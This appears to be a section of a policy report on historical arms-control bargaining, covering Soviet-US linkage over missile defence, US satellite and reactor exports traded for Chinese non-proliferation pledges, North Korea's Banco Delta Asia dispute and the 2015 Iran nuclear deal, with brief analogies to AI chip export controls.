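Gorbachev had hoped that the INF Treaty would lead to a strategic arms treaty in 1988, but he still linked strategic weapons to missile defence. Moscow would halve its strategic weapons only if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. Washington offered seven, although Reagan had offered ten at Reykjavik. At the 1987 summit the two leaders avoided the disagreement by endorsing a promise for "a specified period of time", which Nazarkin calls a "lip-stick compromise" that solved nothing.

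Nazarkin had proposed a solution to Shevardnadze in February 1986. He thought it awkward to sign one treaty promising not to withdraw from another. Moscow could instead sign the strategic treaty without that promise, and state that it would withdraw from it if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. Shevardnadze took notes but did not react. Three years later Nazarkin became head of the Soviet delegation, and his idea went into its instructions for a meeting in Wyoming in September 1989.

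There Shevardnadze told the new secretary of state, James Baker, that Moscow would complete the strategic treaty without an agreement on defences. The two men immediately disagreed about whether the concession had conditions. Shevardnadze said the Soviet Union kept the right to leave the new treaty if Washington broke the existing one on missile defence, while Baker called the concession unconditional, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disagreement Seen on Soviet Concession*. In this report's terms, Moscow had replaced a precondition with a threat of linked enforcement. Baker pointed out that the draft already let either side withdraw with six months' notice if its supreme interests required it. Moscow could therefore leave whether or not Washington accepted its reservation, so the two sides could go on without settling the disagreement.

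The United States then nearly created a link of its own. In October 1990 the chief American negotiator, Richard Burt, warned Baker in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation* against asking the Soviet side to agree explicitly that the United States could test weapons in orbit. He called such a request "reverse linkage" because it would make Soviet acceptance of the American reading of the ABM Treaty a condition for cutting strategic weapons.

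President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) on 31 July 1991. It would reduce American warheads from roughly 13,000 to 9,500, according to Baker's memoir, *The Politics of Diplomacy*. The treaty took nearly two years to finish after the Wyoming meeting because negotiators still had to settle issues such as mobile missiles, bombers and verification.

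### Whether the package was worth holding

There is a strong case that the tie blocked an available deal on intermediate-range missiles. Both sides had accepted the main terms at Reykjavik, and they signed a treaty within ten months of Gorbachev's announcement that he was dropping the tie. But the delay was short, because he made that announcement only four and a half months after the summit. The tie lasted much longer for strategic weapons, but it was one of several obstacles, and a treaty would probably have taken years even without it.

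Supporters of SDI concluded instead that American firmness had won the Soviet concessions. Fred Ikle told the defence secretary in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy* that Moscow would become more interested in reductions as the United States came closer to deploying a shield. Gorbachev's fear of a second arms race gives this view some support, since he told the Politburo that such a race would finish the Soviet Union. But he made his largest concessions as he was becoming less worried about SDI, and in February 1987 his colleagues discussed European opinion, nuclear tests and Reagan's remaining time in office. The economic burden would have pushed him towards cuts even without a shield.

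Moscow got little from holding the package together. It won no lasting limit on SDI, and the American offer on the ABM Treaty got worse after Reykjavik. It did learn how highly Reagan valued the programme, since he had turned down the elimination of all nuclear weapons to protect it. Washington learned more, because by the end of the summit Gorbachev had revealed that he could accept having no SS-20s in Europe and halved strategic forces, and he could not easily take that back. According to Nazarkin, the terms the two sides worked out at Reykjavik became the framework for START, although neither had formally agreed to them.

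These gains came from discussing the issues together, without making each agreement wait for all the others. Moscow's demands also did not reliably show what it would accept. In 1986 Gorbachev called confining SDI to the laboratory a matter of principle, but by September 1989 his deputy foreign minister was offering to accept "some testing of devices in space", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shevardnadze, Baker Clash on 3rd World Policy*. American negotiators could not have known in 1986 whether Moscow would keep to its position.

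Strategic weapons and defences remained linked in substance after the legal link ended, as chips and a cap on AI training also would. Before signing START, Moscow repeated that it might withdraw from START if the United States violated or abandoned the ABM Treaty. When Washington left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, Russia stayed in START but responded the next day by declaring that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads and had never come into force.

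## American satellites and reactors for Chinese non-proliferation pledges, 1991 to 2002

The closest precedent for trading access to chips for AI safety commitments comes from the 1990s, when the United States used its export controls on satellites, computers and nuclear reactors to obtain arms control commitments from China. It wanted China to stop helping other countries build missiles and nuclear weapons. China repeatedly promised to limit its missile exports, but American officials kept finding sales that the latest promise did not clearly cover. China changed its conduct on nuclear exports much more than on missile exports.

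### Missile sales and satellite launches

In 1988 American officials discovered that China had sold Saudi Arabia about 30 DF-3 missiles, which had a range of 2,650 kilometres. The sale reportedly earned close to $3 billion for Poly Technologies, a company run by the Chinese army's general staff, according to *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002). This doctoral thesis draws on interviews with American and Chinese officials. Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms had cut military orders, so Chinese arms factories needed foreign customers. Aerospace companies were developing two smaller missiles for export. Syria wanted the M-9, which had a range of 600 kilometres, and Pakistan wanted the M-11, which had a range of about 300 kilometres.

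The Reagan administration hoped to replace China's income from missile sales. In September 1988 the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, told Deng Xiaoping that Washington was ready to let Chinese rockets launch American-made satellites, and Deng gave a vague assurance of restraint in missile sales. Each American satellite needed an export licence to travel to a Chinese launch site, so Washington could grant or withhold the business one satellite at a time. Chinese companies charged $15 million to $30 million per launch and would have needed at least a hundred launches to match the missile sale to Saudi Arabia. But few customers would ever buy missiles on that scale, while launches could become a steady trade.

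In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, and Washington stopped licensing satellites for launch in China. A 1990 law kept this ban but let the president waive it if he judged that to be in the national interest. In *China*, a Congressional Research Service report, Kan (2003) counts 13 waivers covering 20 satellite projects. From 1991 Washington also withheld satellite licences as a penalty for Chinese missile exports, so concessions on missiles could end that penalty but leave the Tiananmen ban in place.

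### What Washington asked China to accept

American negotiators wanted China to accept the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States and six allies had announced in 1987. It is a voluntary arrangement in which each government applies common guidelines to its own exports. Under these guidelines, governments should almost always refuse to export complete missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. They should also control the parts, materials and equipment listed in an annex.

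Chinese officials objected that China had no say in making these rules. They also thought the rules unfair because they restricted missiles, which were among the few weapons China could sell competitively, but not strike aircraft, which could carry the same warheads and which the United States exported in large numbers. These objections were probably more than a bargaining position, since Chinese specialists were also sceptical of the rules in journals meant only for internal readers.

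The M-11's advertised range was 290 kilometres with an 800-kilogram payload, just under the regime's 300-kilometre threshold. Beijing went by that figure, but Washington considered the missile covered because it would fly more than 300 kilometres with a lighter, 500-kilogram warhead.

### The sanctions of 1991 and the promise that ended them

In mid-1990 American intelligence detected the delivery of an M-11 training missile and a launcher to Pakistan. On 27 May 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced sanctions on two Chinese aerospace companies. The sanctions took effect in June and blocked licences for satellites to be launched in China, high-speed computers and missile technology. Two days after the announcement Bush renewed China's normal tariffs, rejecting proposals in Congress to make them depend on human rights and arms exports. He wanted a penalty small enough to leave the rest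 of the relationship intact.

An American envoy offered in June to hold back the sanctions if China adhered to the missile regime. Beijing refused, but announced during his visit that it was considering joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it joined the following year. In November, after difficult talks in Beijing, Secretary of State James Baker announced that China intended to follow the regime's guidelines and would apply them to the M-9 and M-11. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that China "may consider observing" the guidelines. Washington insisted on a written promise, and Bush asked Premier Li Peng for one in person. A letter arrived in February 1992, and Bush waived the sanctions on 23 March.

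Medeiros gives the sanctions much of the credit, because American officials had made clear what China had to do to end them. But Beijing had turned down nearly the same terms in June. By November it could also gain a public visit from the American secretary of state, the first by a senior American official since Tiananmen. Deng was competing with conservatives who wanted to confront the West. He needed to show that engagement brought results, so the visit may have mattered to him as much as the satellites.

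China cancelled its M-9 contract with Syria, even though Syria had made a down payment. This is the clearest case of the bargaining stopping a missile sale. The promise about the M-11 was much weaker. Baker told Congress that it covered the missile, but years later acknowledged that it probably did not. He also recalled that the Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, had refused to write that China "will observe" the guidelines and insisted on "intends to observe". Baker took this as a tactful warning that someone in China's defence industry might cheat.

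### Fighters for Taiwan, missiles for Pakistan

In September 1992 Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters for $5.8 billion. The United States had said in a 1982 joint communiqué that its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed recent levels and would gradually fall. Supporters of the sale pointed out that China was buying advanced Russian fighters. Bush was also far behind Bill Clinton in the polls, and he announced the decision at the Texas factory that would build the aircraft.

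For most of that year China had not acted on its M-11 contract with Pakistan. In November it delivered 34 of the missiles, according to later testimony by Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center. Medeiros concludes that this was probably retaliation for the F-16s, and the timing supports his conclusion. But China already had a contract and a close military partnership with Pakistan, and its pledge had a loophole, so it might have delivered the missiles later anyway.

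From then on, Chinese negotiators tied the two issues together. They argued that arming Taiwan was itself a form of proliferation, and that if Washington could read the 1982 communiqué loosely, Beijing could do the same with its missile promises. This was linked enforcement, in which China responded to what it saw as a breach on Taiwan by withdrawing cooperation on missiles, as it would do with cooperation on other subjects in the 2020s. American delegations were poorly prepared for this because the non-proliferation specialists who led them had no authority to discuss Taiwan.

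### The sanctions of 1993 and the joint statement of 1994

The Clinton administration imposed new sanctions on 24 August 1993 over China's missile-related transfers to Pakistan. The State Department said it had enough evidence that China had sent missile parts, but not complete missiles. The CIA disagreed, and its conclusion would have required heavier penalties. The sanctions covered ten or eleven Chinese companies, depending on the account, and again stopped satellite exports. Beijing replied that it had accepted the missile guidelines in return for the lifting of the earlier sanctions, and would now have to reconsider that commitment.

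A false alarm made matters worse that summer. American intelligence reported that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. President Jiang Zemin personally assured the American ambassador that it was not. American ships and aircraft followed the Yinhe, which spent about three weeks at sea before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. Washington did not apologise. Some Chinese officials had been willing to believe the American report over their own government's investigation, and the search left them less willing to trust such reports again. Beijing could now cite the Yinhe when Washington accused it of exporting missiles.

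Washington then tried rewards. It offered to waive the sanctions in return for a firmer commitment, but China did not answer. In December Clinton approved the sale of a supercomputer to China, and his administration exempted some communications satellites from the ban. China resumed talks in January 1994 but conceded little. American satellite makers were lobbying against the sanctions at the time, according to Kan, so Beijing had some reason to expect the sanctions to end without a concession.

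The missile talks began to progress after Clinton stopped linking tariffs to human rights. In 1993 he had said that China would keep its normal tariffs only if its human rights record improved. It barely improved, but in mid-1994 he renewed the tariffs and dropped the condition. That autumn Chinese officials proposed a settlement of the missile dispute, the first time they had taken the initiative on the subject. Their offer supports Medeiros's view that Chinese leaders would bargain over missiles once they no longer thought Washington was threatening their political system, since Clinton's retreat could instead have encouraged Beijing to hold out for a similar retreat on missiles.

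In a joint statement of 4 October 1994, China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Because this wording applied to a missile's capability rather than its advertised range, it covered the M-11. The promise was also slightly stricter than the Missile Technology Control Regime, which allows rare exceptions. Clinton waived the sanctions on 1 November.

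China seems to have kept this promise as written. It stopped exporting complete missiles of that class, but Chinese companies kept selling the means to make them. They helped Pakistan build a missile factory at Rawalpindi, whose existence the Pentagon confirmed in 1997. They also sold Iran machine tools, gyroscopes and other equipment for a missile with a range of only 180 kilometres, which no international rule covered. Iran may have used the same equipment for longer-range missiles. When American officials protested in 1995, a Chinese vice foreign minister told them for the first time that China's commitment did not include the regime's annex, which lists components and production equipment. A factory can keep producing missiles, so China's help after 1994 may have added more to Pakistan's arsenal in the long run than the 34 M-11s did.

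### The satellite offer of 1998

Relations improved in 1997 as Clinton and Jiang prepared to meet in Washington. China agreed to stop selling Iran two types of anti-ship cruise missile that the missile regime did not restrict. This was a larger concession than China had recently made in exchange for satellites, and Jiang accepted it despite criticism from the army and the arms industry. In return, Clinton privately assured him that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, and American officials later repeated the assurance in public.

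The administration nevertheless prepared a larger commercial offer. A secret White House memorandum of 12 March 1998, which the Washington Times soon printed, proposed a higher quota of satellite launches, a blanket waiver of the Tiananmen sanctions on satellites, and American support for Chinese membership of the missile regime. In return, China would have to control exports of everything on the regime's list and stop helping missile programmes in Iran, Pakistan and other countries. John Holum, a senior State Department official, took the offer to Beijing in April, and the Chinese turned it down. Medeiros judged that Washington was offering commercial rewards in what had become a political dispute about Taiwan. By then, Chinese companies were also launching satellites for customers in France, Italy and Australia, so more American business was probably worth less to them than in 1988.

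Washington would have had trouble delivering its side in any case. In April 1998 the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes. A Chinese rocket carrying a Loral satellite had exploded in February 1996, and insurers wanted an outside review of China's explanation before covering further launches. The companies allegedly shared their findings with China without permission. Space rockets and long-range missiles use much of the same technology. A CIA comparison of eleven categories of equipment found that six were the same for both, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles.

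The reward for restraint in missile exports might therefore help China improve its own missiles. Critics of chip sales make a similar objection today. Kan reports mixed evidence on how much the reward helped. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no sign that China had built American technology into its deployed long-range missiles, but concluded that what Chinese engineers had learned could improve present and future missiles. After explosions destroyed American-built satellites in 1992, 1995 and 1996, China reported 27 successful launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002. That record is consistent with the suspicion that American advice had helped, though Chinese engineers may have solved the problems themselves.

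In May 1998 the House of Representatives voted 364 to 54 to prohibit satellite exports to China. Later that year Congress passed a milder law that moved satellite licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department, which treated satellites as weapons, and required a detailed justification for each waiver. The law also stated Congress's opposition to a blanket waiver, which the administration had offered Beijing months earlier. Clinton issued a waiver in February 1998, and neither he nor his successor issued another in the next five years. Congress had similarly weakened a bargain with Moscow by capping credits in 1974, but this time it objected to the export Washington was offering.

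### The pledge of 2000 and the rules of 2002

American and Chinese officials reached another agreement on 21 November 2000. The Chinese foreign ministry declared that China had no intention of helping any country in any way to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. This closed the 1995 gap, because help "in any way" includes parts and know-how. China also promised to publish a full list of the missile-related goods it would control "at an early date", according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*.

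On the same day, the State Department announced that Chinese organisations had contributed to missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran. It waived the penalties on those organisations but penalised the Pakistani and Iranian recipients. It also agreed to resume processing satellite licences, without promising to approve any. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Analysis of Missile Control Agreement between China and the U.S* (2007) pointed out that China had made similar promises in 1992 and 1994.

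This bargain lasted less than a year. On 1 September 2001 the George W. Bush administration sanctioned the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for supplying missile technology to Pakistan. American law defined the offending party so broadly that the penalty stopped satellite exports to all of China's aerospace organisations. China lost the main reward in the agreement because of one company's sales. This gave Beijing a strong reason to control its exporters, but better behaviour by the space companies would not bring their launches back.

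China published its missile export rules and control list on 25 August 2002, 21 months after promising them. The rules required exporters to register and obtain a licence for each sale, and the list resembled the annex of the Missile Technology Control Regime. The American deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, was about to arrive in Beijing, and Jiang was due to visit Bush in Texas in October. The sanctions were still in force and China had launched no commercial satellites since 2000, so it had to act before it received anything in return. It may have hoped to revive the launches, but the timing suggests that it also wanted the summit to go well.

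The rules gave the Chinese government a legal basis for stopping its companies, but they did not end the dispute. In September 2003 the United States sanctioned Norinco, a large state-owned arms manufacturer, for missile proliferation. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2012) still listed Pakistan among the reported recipients of Chinese technology.

### Reactors and the end of nuclear cooperation with Iran

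The bargaining over nuclear exports began earlier and went better. In July 1985 the two governments signed an agreement that would let American companies sell China nuclear reactors. China was suspected of helping Pakistan with its nuclear weapons, and Congress forbade exports under the agreement until the president certified that China met several conditions on non-proliferation. The sanctions law of 1990 suspended nuclear cooperation and added conditions. No president issued the certification for more than twelve years.

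China changed its position step by step. In 1992 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires international inspections, called safeguards, on nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons. The treaty did not settle how China would treat Pakistan, which had refused to join it. In 1996 American officials learned that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for machines that enrich uranium. That May, China pledged not to assist any nuclear facility that lacked safeguards. It issued rules on nuclear exports in September 1997 and a month later joined the Zangger Committee, a group of suppliers that keeps a common list of goods requiring safeguards.

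The last American demand was that China stop selling civilian nuclear technology to Iran, although the treaty allowed such sales under inspection because Iran was a member. At the summit of October 1997, China promised to begin no new nuclear cooperation with Iran after finishing two small projects, and it abandoned a plant that would have converted uranium into the gas used for enrichment. Clinton issued the certification in January 1998, and the 1985 agreement came into operation in March.

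China kept this promise much better than its missile promises. Medeiros found that by the early 2000s, China's nuclear exports were few and under safeguards. But Iran kept what it had already received, and later built the conversion plant itself with the help of Chinese designs.

The order in which the two sides acted may partly explain the difference. In the missile talks, Washington lifted its sanctions in return for a promise and learned afterwards how Beijing interpreted it. In the nuclear talks, China had issued its export rules and joined the suppliers' committee before Clinton certified anything. The demand about Iran also left little room for interpretation. It is easier to see whether a reactor project continues than whether a machine tool will make parts for a missile with a range of 180 kilometres or for one with a longer range.

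American reactors were probably only a modest incentive for China. It had bought nuclear power stations from France, Canada and Russia while the American agreement was on hold, and it ordered none from an American company until 2007. Jiang's state visit, the first to Washington by a Chinese president in twelve years, was a more immediate reason to settle.

### China's own reasons for restraint

After 1991, Chinese arms exporters had less reason to sell complete missiles, regardless of American policy. The Iran-Iraq war had ended, and cheap Russian weapons were widely available. Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War made Chinese arms look inferior, and Beijing limited profits on arms exports to 5%. Many of the army's companies moved into hotels, property and tourism. Satellite launches were more profitable and less risky than most missile sales. The American offer of 1988 may therefore have contributed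 to the change, but some of it would have happened anyway.

The government's weak control over its exporters also makes Chinese conduct hard to interpret. In the 1980s the army's companies competed with those of the defence industry for the same customers. Relatives of senior leaders ran several of these companies, including Deng's son-in-law at Poly Technologies. Beijing did not publish its first general regulations on military exports until 1997. The foreign ministry may not have known about, or been able to stop, some of the sales that Washington treated as broken promises. Others, such as the M-11 delivery, needed high-level approval.

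Iran Watch reports that major confirmed transfers of nuclear-capable missiles ended after China's mid-1990s commitments. The timing alone cannot show whether the commitments or the shrinking market ended them. Medeiros thinks American policy made a lasting difference, and that it achieved far more on nuclear exports than on missiles. He thinks this is partly because Chinese officials came to accept that the spread of nuclear weapons endangered China too, while few of them thought the same about missiles with conventional warheads. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's *Reluctant Restraint*, his later book argues that American diplomacy also helped China recognise the dangers of proliferation. Two decades of talks had required Beijing to train specialists in the subject, some of whom later wrote its export rules.

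## Sanctions and nuclear limits in North Korea and Iran

In the 1990s, the United States bargained with China over what Chinese companies sold abroad. With North Korea and Iran, it wanted to limit the countries' own nuclear programmes, and it applied pressure mainly by cutting off their access to dollars and to the banks that handle them. American officials said their action against a bank North Korea used was unrelated to the nuclear talks, but North Korea linked the two anyway. With Iran, negotiators deliberately traded sanctions relief for nuclear limits and kept most other disputes out of the deal.

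### A bank in Macau and a statement in Beijing

North Korea, the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea began six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons in August 2003 and reached a statement of principles on 19 September 2005. North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes, and the others offered energy aid and steps towards normal relations. In the *Joint Statement of the Fourth Round of the Six-Party Talks* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2005), the six agreed to proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action", but they did not settle who had to do what first.

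Four days earlier, the US Treasury had announced a finding that Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, was a "primary money laundering concern" under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act. *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial Institution* (2005), a notice from the Treasury's financial crimes office (FinCEN), explains that the Treasury needs only "reasonable grounds" for such a finding. It can then order American banks to take up to five special measures, which range from keeping extra records to closing the foreign bank's correspondent accounts, the accounts a bank holds at other banks to make payments through them. Without such accounts in the United States, a bank can hardly handle dollars.

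In the notice, the Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia of serving North Korean agencies and front companies for more than 20 years and of accepting counterfeit dollars from them. The bank was tiny, with about 340 employees and $35 million in equity. The Treasury only proposed to close the bank's American accounts, and froze no money itself. But depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, and Macau's authorities took over the bank and froze 52 accounts connected with North Korea, according to *In the News*, a chronology by the National Committee on North Korea, an American group that favours engagement. The accounts held about $25 million. Other banks feared similar treatment, and by April 2006 at least two dozen financial institutions had restricted or ended their dealings with North Korea.

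It is unclear how far Washington meant the measure to affect the talks. The investigation began long before the joint statement, and the law required the Treasury to consult the secretary of state before making its finding. Yet in Arms Control Today's *North Korean Talks Hit Impasse*, a State Department official said that nobody had consulted the department about the timing, adding that "these things have a life of their own". Other current and former officials told the magazine that they had also seen action against North Korea's criminal income as a way to make it compromise on nuclear weapons. Some of their colleagues hoped it would change the regime. Parts of the administration therefore wanted the link, even if nobody had planned to make the two announcements in the same week.

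### The boycott and the nuclear test

When the six parties met again in November 2005, the North Koreans talked about almost nothing except the bank. An American official told Arms Control Today that they discussed a plan to dismantle their nuclear programme but decided not to submit it formally, citing the bank. They then refused to return until Washington lifted what they called financial sanctions. Washington called this a law enforcement matter and offered only a briefing on American banking rules, which Pyongyang turned down. American negotiators could not bargain over North Korea's precondition while their government denied that the bank and the nuclear talks were connected.

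The Foreign Service Journal (2007) describes chances to negotiate that Washington passed up. In March 2006 North Korea proposed a bilateral channel to settle the banking dispute, but the administration did not let its negotiator, Christopher Hill, pursue the offer. In April it kept him from talking directly with his counterpart, Kim Gye Gwan, in Tokyo. Kim told reporters that a delay would do no harm, since North Korea could "make more deterrents" in the meantime. North Korea tested seven missiles in July and its first nuclear device on 9 October.

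Three weeks after the nuclear test, Hill told Kim that they would find a way to address the financial measures within the six-party process, and Pyongyang agreed to return to the talks. On 13 February 2007 the parties agreed that North Korea would shut down its reactor at Yongbyon, the source of its plutonium, within 60 days and would receive 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil. According to Kerr's *North Korea Talks Stalled by Banking Dispute*, Washington pledged to resolve the bank dispute within 30 days to get this agreement.

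### Returning 25 million dollars

On 14 March 2007 the Treasury made its ban on the bank final, which ended the investigation and left Macau free to release the accounts. Five days later the Treasury announced that the money would go to a North Korean account at the Bank of China in Beijing, and that Pyongyang had pledged to spend it on humanitarian and educational purposes. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Statement by DAS Glaser on the Disposition of DPRK-Related Funds* also said that the ban "remains in place".

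The ban obstructed the refund because American banks could not deal with Banco Delta Asia even indirectly, and banks elsewhere refused to handle money from it. Washington thought North Korea could simply withdraw the cash, but most analysts believed Pyongyang wanted a bank transfer because it would show that the financial system was open to it again. Kim left Beijing in March without negotiating. North Korea then missed its 14 April deadline for closing the reactor, although Washington maintained that Macau had unblocked the accounts on 10 April, as Arms Control Today's *North Korea Misses Disarmament Deadline* reported.

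In June American diplomats found a way to send the money through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Russia's central bank and a commercial bank in the Russian far east. The Russians wanted protection first, and a leaked cable from the U.S. Embassy in Moscow, *Transmittal of USG Assurances Regarding Banco Delta Asia* (2007), contains five written promises covering a transfer of about $23 million. Washington promised not to take legal action against the Russian parties under any American law, to support them if anyone else challenged the transfer, and to pay the expenses of such a challenge. On 25 June Pyongyang declared the matter settled. It shut down Yongbyon and related facilities on 14 July, three months late. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, confirmed the shutdown, which covered five facilities (IAEA, 2007).

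### Wrecked talks or wasted leverage

Critics of the Treasury's action believe it wrecked a promising negotiation. The Foreign Service Journal points out that North Korea had one or two bombs' worth of plutonium when George W. Bush took office in 2001, and between seven and nine bombs' worth six years later. The bank dispute can explain only a small part of this increase. North Korea had resumed plutonium production in 2003. The Yongbyon reactor makes roughly one bomb's worth a year, so the 22 months between the Treasury's announcement and the reactor's shutdown account for perhaps two bombs.

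The two sides also disagreed about who should act first. The day after the joint statement, Pyongyang said it would not give up its weapons until it received a nuclear power reactor. Washington wanted the nuclear facilities closed before it gave any reward. The talks might have deadlocked over this even without the bank dispute, but that dispute stalled them for more than a year, and North Korea tested a bomb during that time.

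David Asher, who ran the State Department's campaign against North Korea's criminal income until 2005, drew the opposite lesson. In *The Impact of U.S. Policy on North Korean Illicit Activities*, Asher (2007) told Congress that Pyongyang had lost far more than $25 million because banks around the world had shut it out. He would rather have offered ten times as much in development aid than returned "dirty money". He also reported a view that the measure had persuaded North Korea to sign the joint statement, which is hard to believe because the Treasury acted only four days before the signing and most banks reacted after it. In *Pressuring North Korea*, Asher (2013) argued that Washington could have intensified the pressure until North Korea gave up its nuclear programme.

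Washington softened its demands. In December 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service, American negotiators said they could resolve the matter if North Korea punished the counterfeiters and destroyed their equipment. Three months later they accepted a promise about how Pyongyang would spend the money. Even some advocates of diplomacy objected to returning about $13 million that Washington itself had linked to crime. Klingner (2007) warned in *Banking Transfer Plays to North Korean Demands* that this set a dangerous precedent for talks with Iran.

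Asher's larger claim has less evidence behind it. North Korea responded to a year of financial isolation with missile and nuclear tests, and China had strong reasons not to let its neighbour collapse. The freeze did give Washington something to bargain with. Pyongyang badly wanted it lifted, and closed a reactor in exchange for that and the fuel oil. This was a reasonable trade, but the shutdown did not last. The talks broke down in December 2008 over how to verify North Korea's account of its programme, and the country tested a second bomb in May 2009.

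### What the Iran agreement exchanged

China promised in 1997 not to start new nuclear cooperation with Iran, but Iran later built its own enrichment plants. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate out uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction.

About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. To raise that share to 3.67%, a level suitable for power stations, a plant must remove about 810 of the other atoms. It must remove about 155 more to reach 20%, and then only about 27 more to reach the 90% typical of weapons. So a country with a large stock of lightly enriched uranium has already done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

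In November 2013 Iran reached an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20% and received $4.2 billion of its own frozen money in instalments, which the six powers could halt if Iran cheated. The United States also dropped its earlier demand that Iran stop enriching altogether. The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed on 14 July 2015.

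Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use (about 203 kilograms of uranium). For ten years it would enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. It also agreed to stop enriching uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, to disable a reactor that could have made plutonium, and to accept closer inspection. American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

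In return, the United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted sanctions on Iran's oil trade and banks in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. Iran regained access to roughly $100 billion held abroad, though the US Treasury thought Iran could freely spend only about half. The United States kept most of its trade embargo, as well as sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights.

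The 2015 nuclear deal protected the United States against cheating much better than it protected Iran. Any other participant could restore UN sanctions on Iran, and neither Russia nor China could veto this. If the United States violated the deal, Iran's only recourse was to stop observing its own nuclear limits.

### Why missiles and regional conflicts stayed out

The agreement did not restrict Iran's ballistic missiles or its support for armed groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. A Security Council resolution passed alongside it kept limits on missile supplies for up to eight years, but only called on Iran not to work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons.

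Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wanted a much broader link. In March 2015 he told the US Congress that the restrictions on Iran's nuclear programme should stay until it stopped attacking its neighbours, supporting terrorism and threatening to destroy Israel. Critics who agreed with him expected Iran to spend part of the recovered money on missiles and militias. They also argued that missiles belonged in the talks because Iran would need them to deliver a bomb. Their most serious objection was that once Washington had lifted its strongest sanctions in return for nuclear limits that would expire, it would have much less to offer or threaten in the other disputes.

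American negotiators replied that a nuclear bomb would make Iran more dangerous in all of those disputes. Wendy Sherman, who led the American team, told senators in 2014 that missiles would matter much less if Iran had no nuclear warhead to put on them. President Barack Obama said in April 2015 that requiring Iran to recognize Israel amounted to demanding that the regime transform itself before any deal.

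A longer agenda would also have divided the countries applying pressure on Iran. Russia and China had supported sanctions to prevent an Iranian bomb, but they had good relations with Tehran and did not want to reduce its influence in the Middle East. Gulf Arab governments, which were not part of the talks, did not want Washington to discuss their region without them. Iran had an ageing air force and remembered Iraq's missile attacks on its cities in the 1980s, so it would have demanded major concessions in return for giving up missiles, perhaps more enrichment or limits on American arms sales to its neighbours.

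The negotiators were probably right that demanding all of this would have prevented an agreement. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, suggested in April 2015 that if the nuclear talks went well, talks on other subjects might follow. But the narrow agenda made the agreement fragile in Washington. The agreement did nothing about the Iranian conduct that angered many members of Congress most, and every Republican senator opposed it. Obama did not submit it as a treaty, which would have needed the support of two thirds of the Senate. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen".

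### The withdrawal and the wider demands

President Trump withdrew from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. Two weeks later his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed 12 demands, which included ending all enrichment, halting development of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, withdrawing Iranian forces from Syria, and ending support for Hezbollah and other armed groups. In return, the United States would lift its sanctions and restore diplomatic and commercial relations. This was the broad package that critics had wanted in 2015, with a larger reward than Obama had offered. But the United States had just left an agreement while Iran was complying with it, so Iran had little reason to expect the reward, and it rejected the list.

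Iran stayed within the nuclear limits for another year while European governments tried, mostly unsuccessfully, to keep trade with it going. From May 2019 it abandoned the limits in stages, and said it would return to them if it got its sanctions relief. It enriched uranium to 4.5% in July 2019, to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. The table compares the agreement's limits with the IAEA's estimates for 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites.

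| | Limit in the 2015 agreement | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of enrichment | 3.67% | 60% |
| Total enriched uranium | 203 kg | 9,875 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | None | 441 kg |
| Enrichment at Fordow | None | Up to 60% |

The IAEA considers about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten.

Supporters of the withdrawal can answer that Iran produced all of its 60% uranium after President Joe Biden took office in January 2021, when Washington was enforcing its oil sanctions less strictly. The limit on centrifuges would also have expired in early 2026. But the limits on enrichment and the stockpile would have lasted until 2031. Between 2018 and 2021, when the pressure was heaviest, Iran abandoned the nuclear limits and made no concessions on missiles or armed groups.

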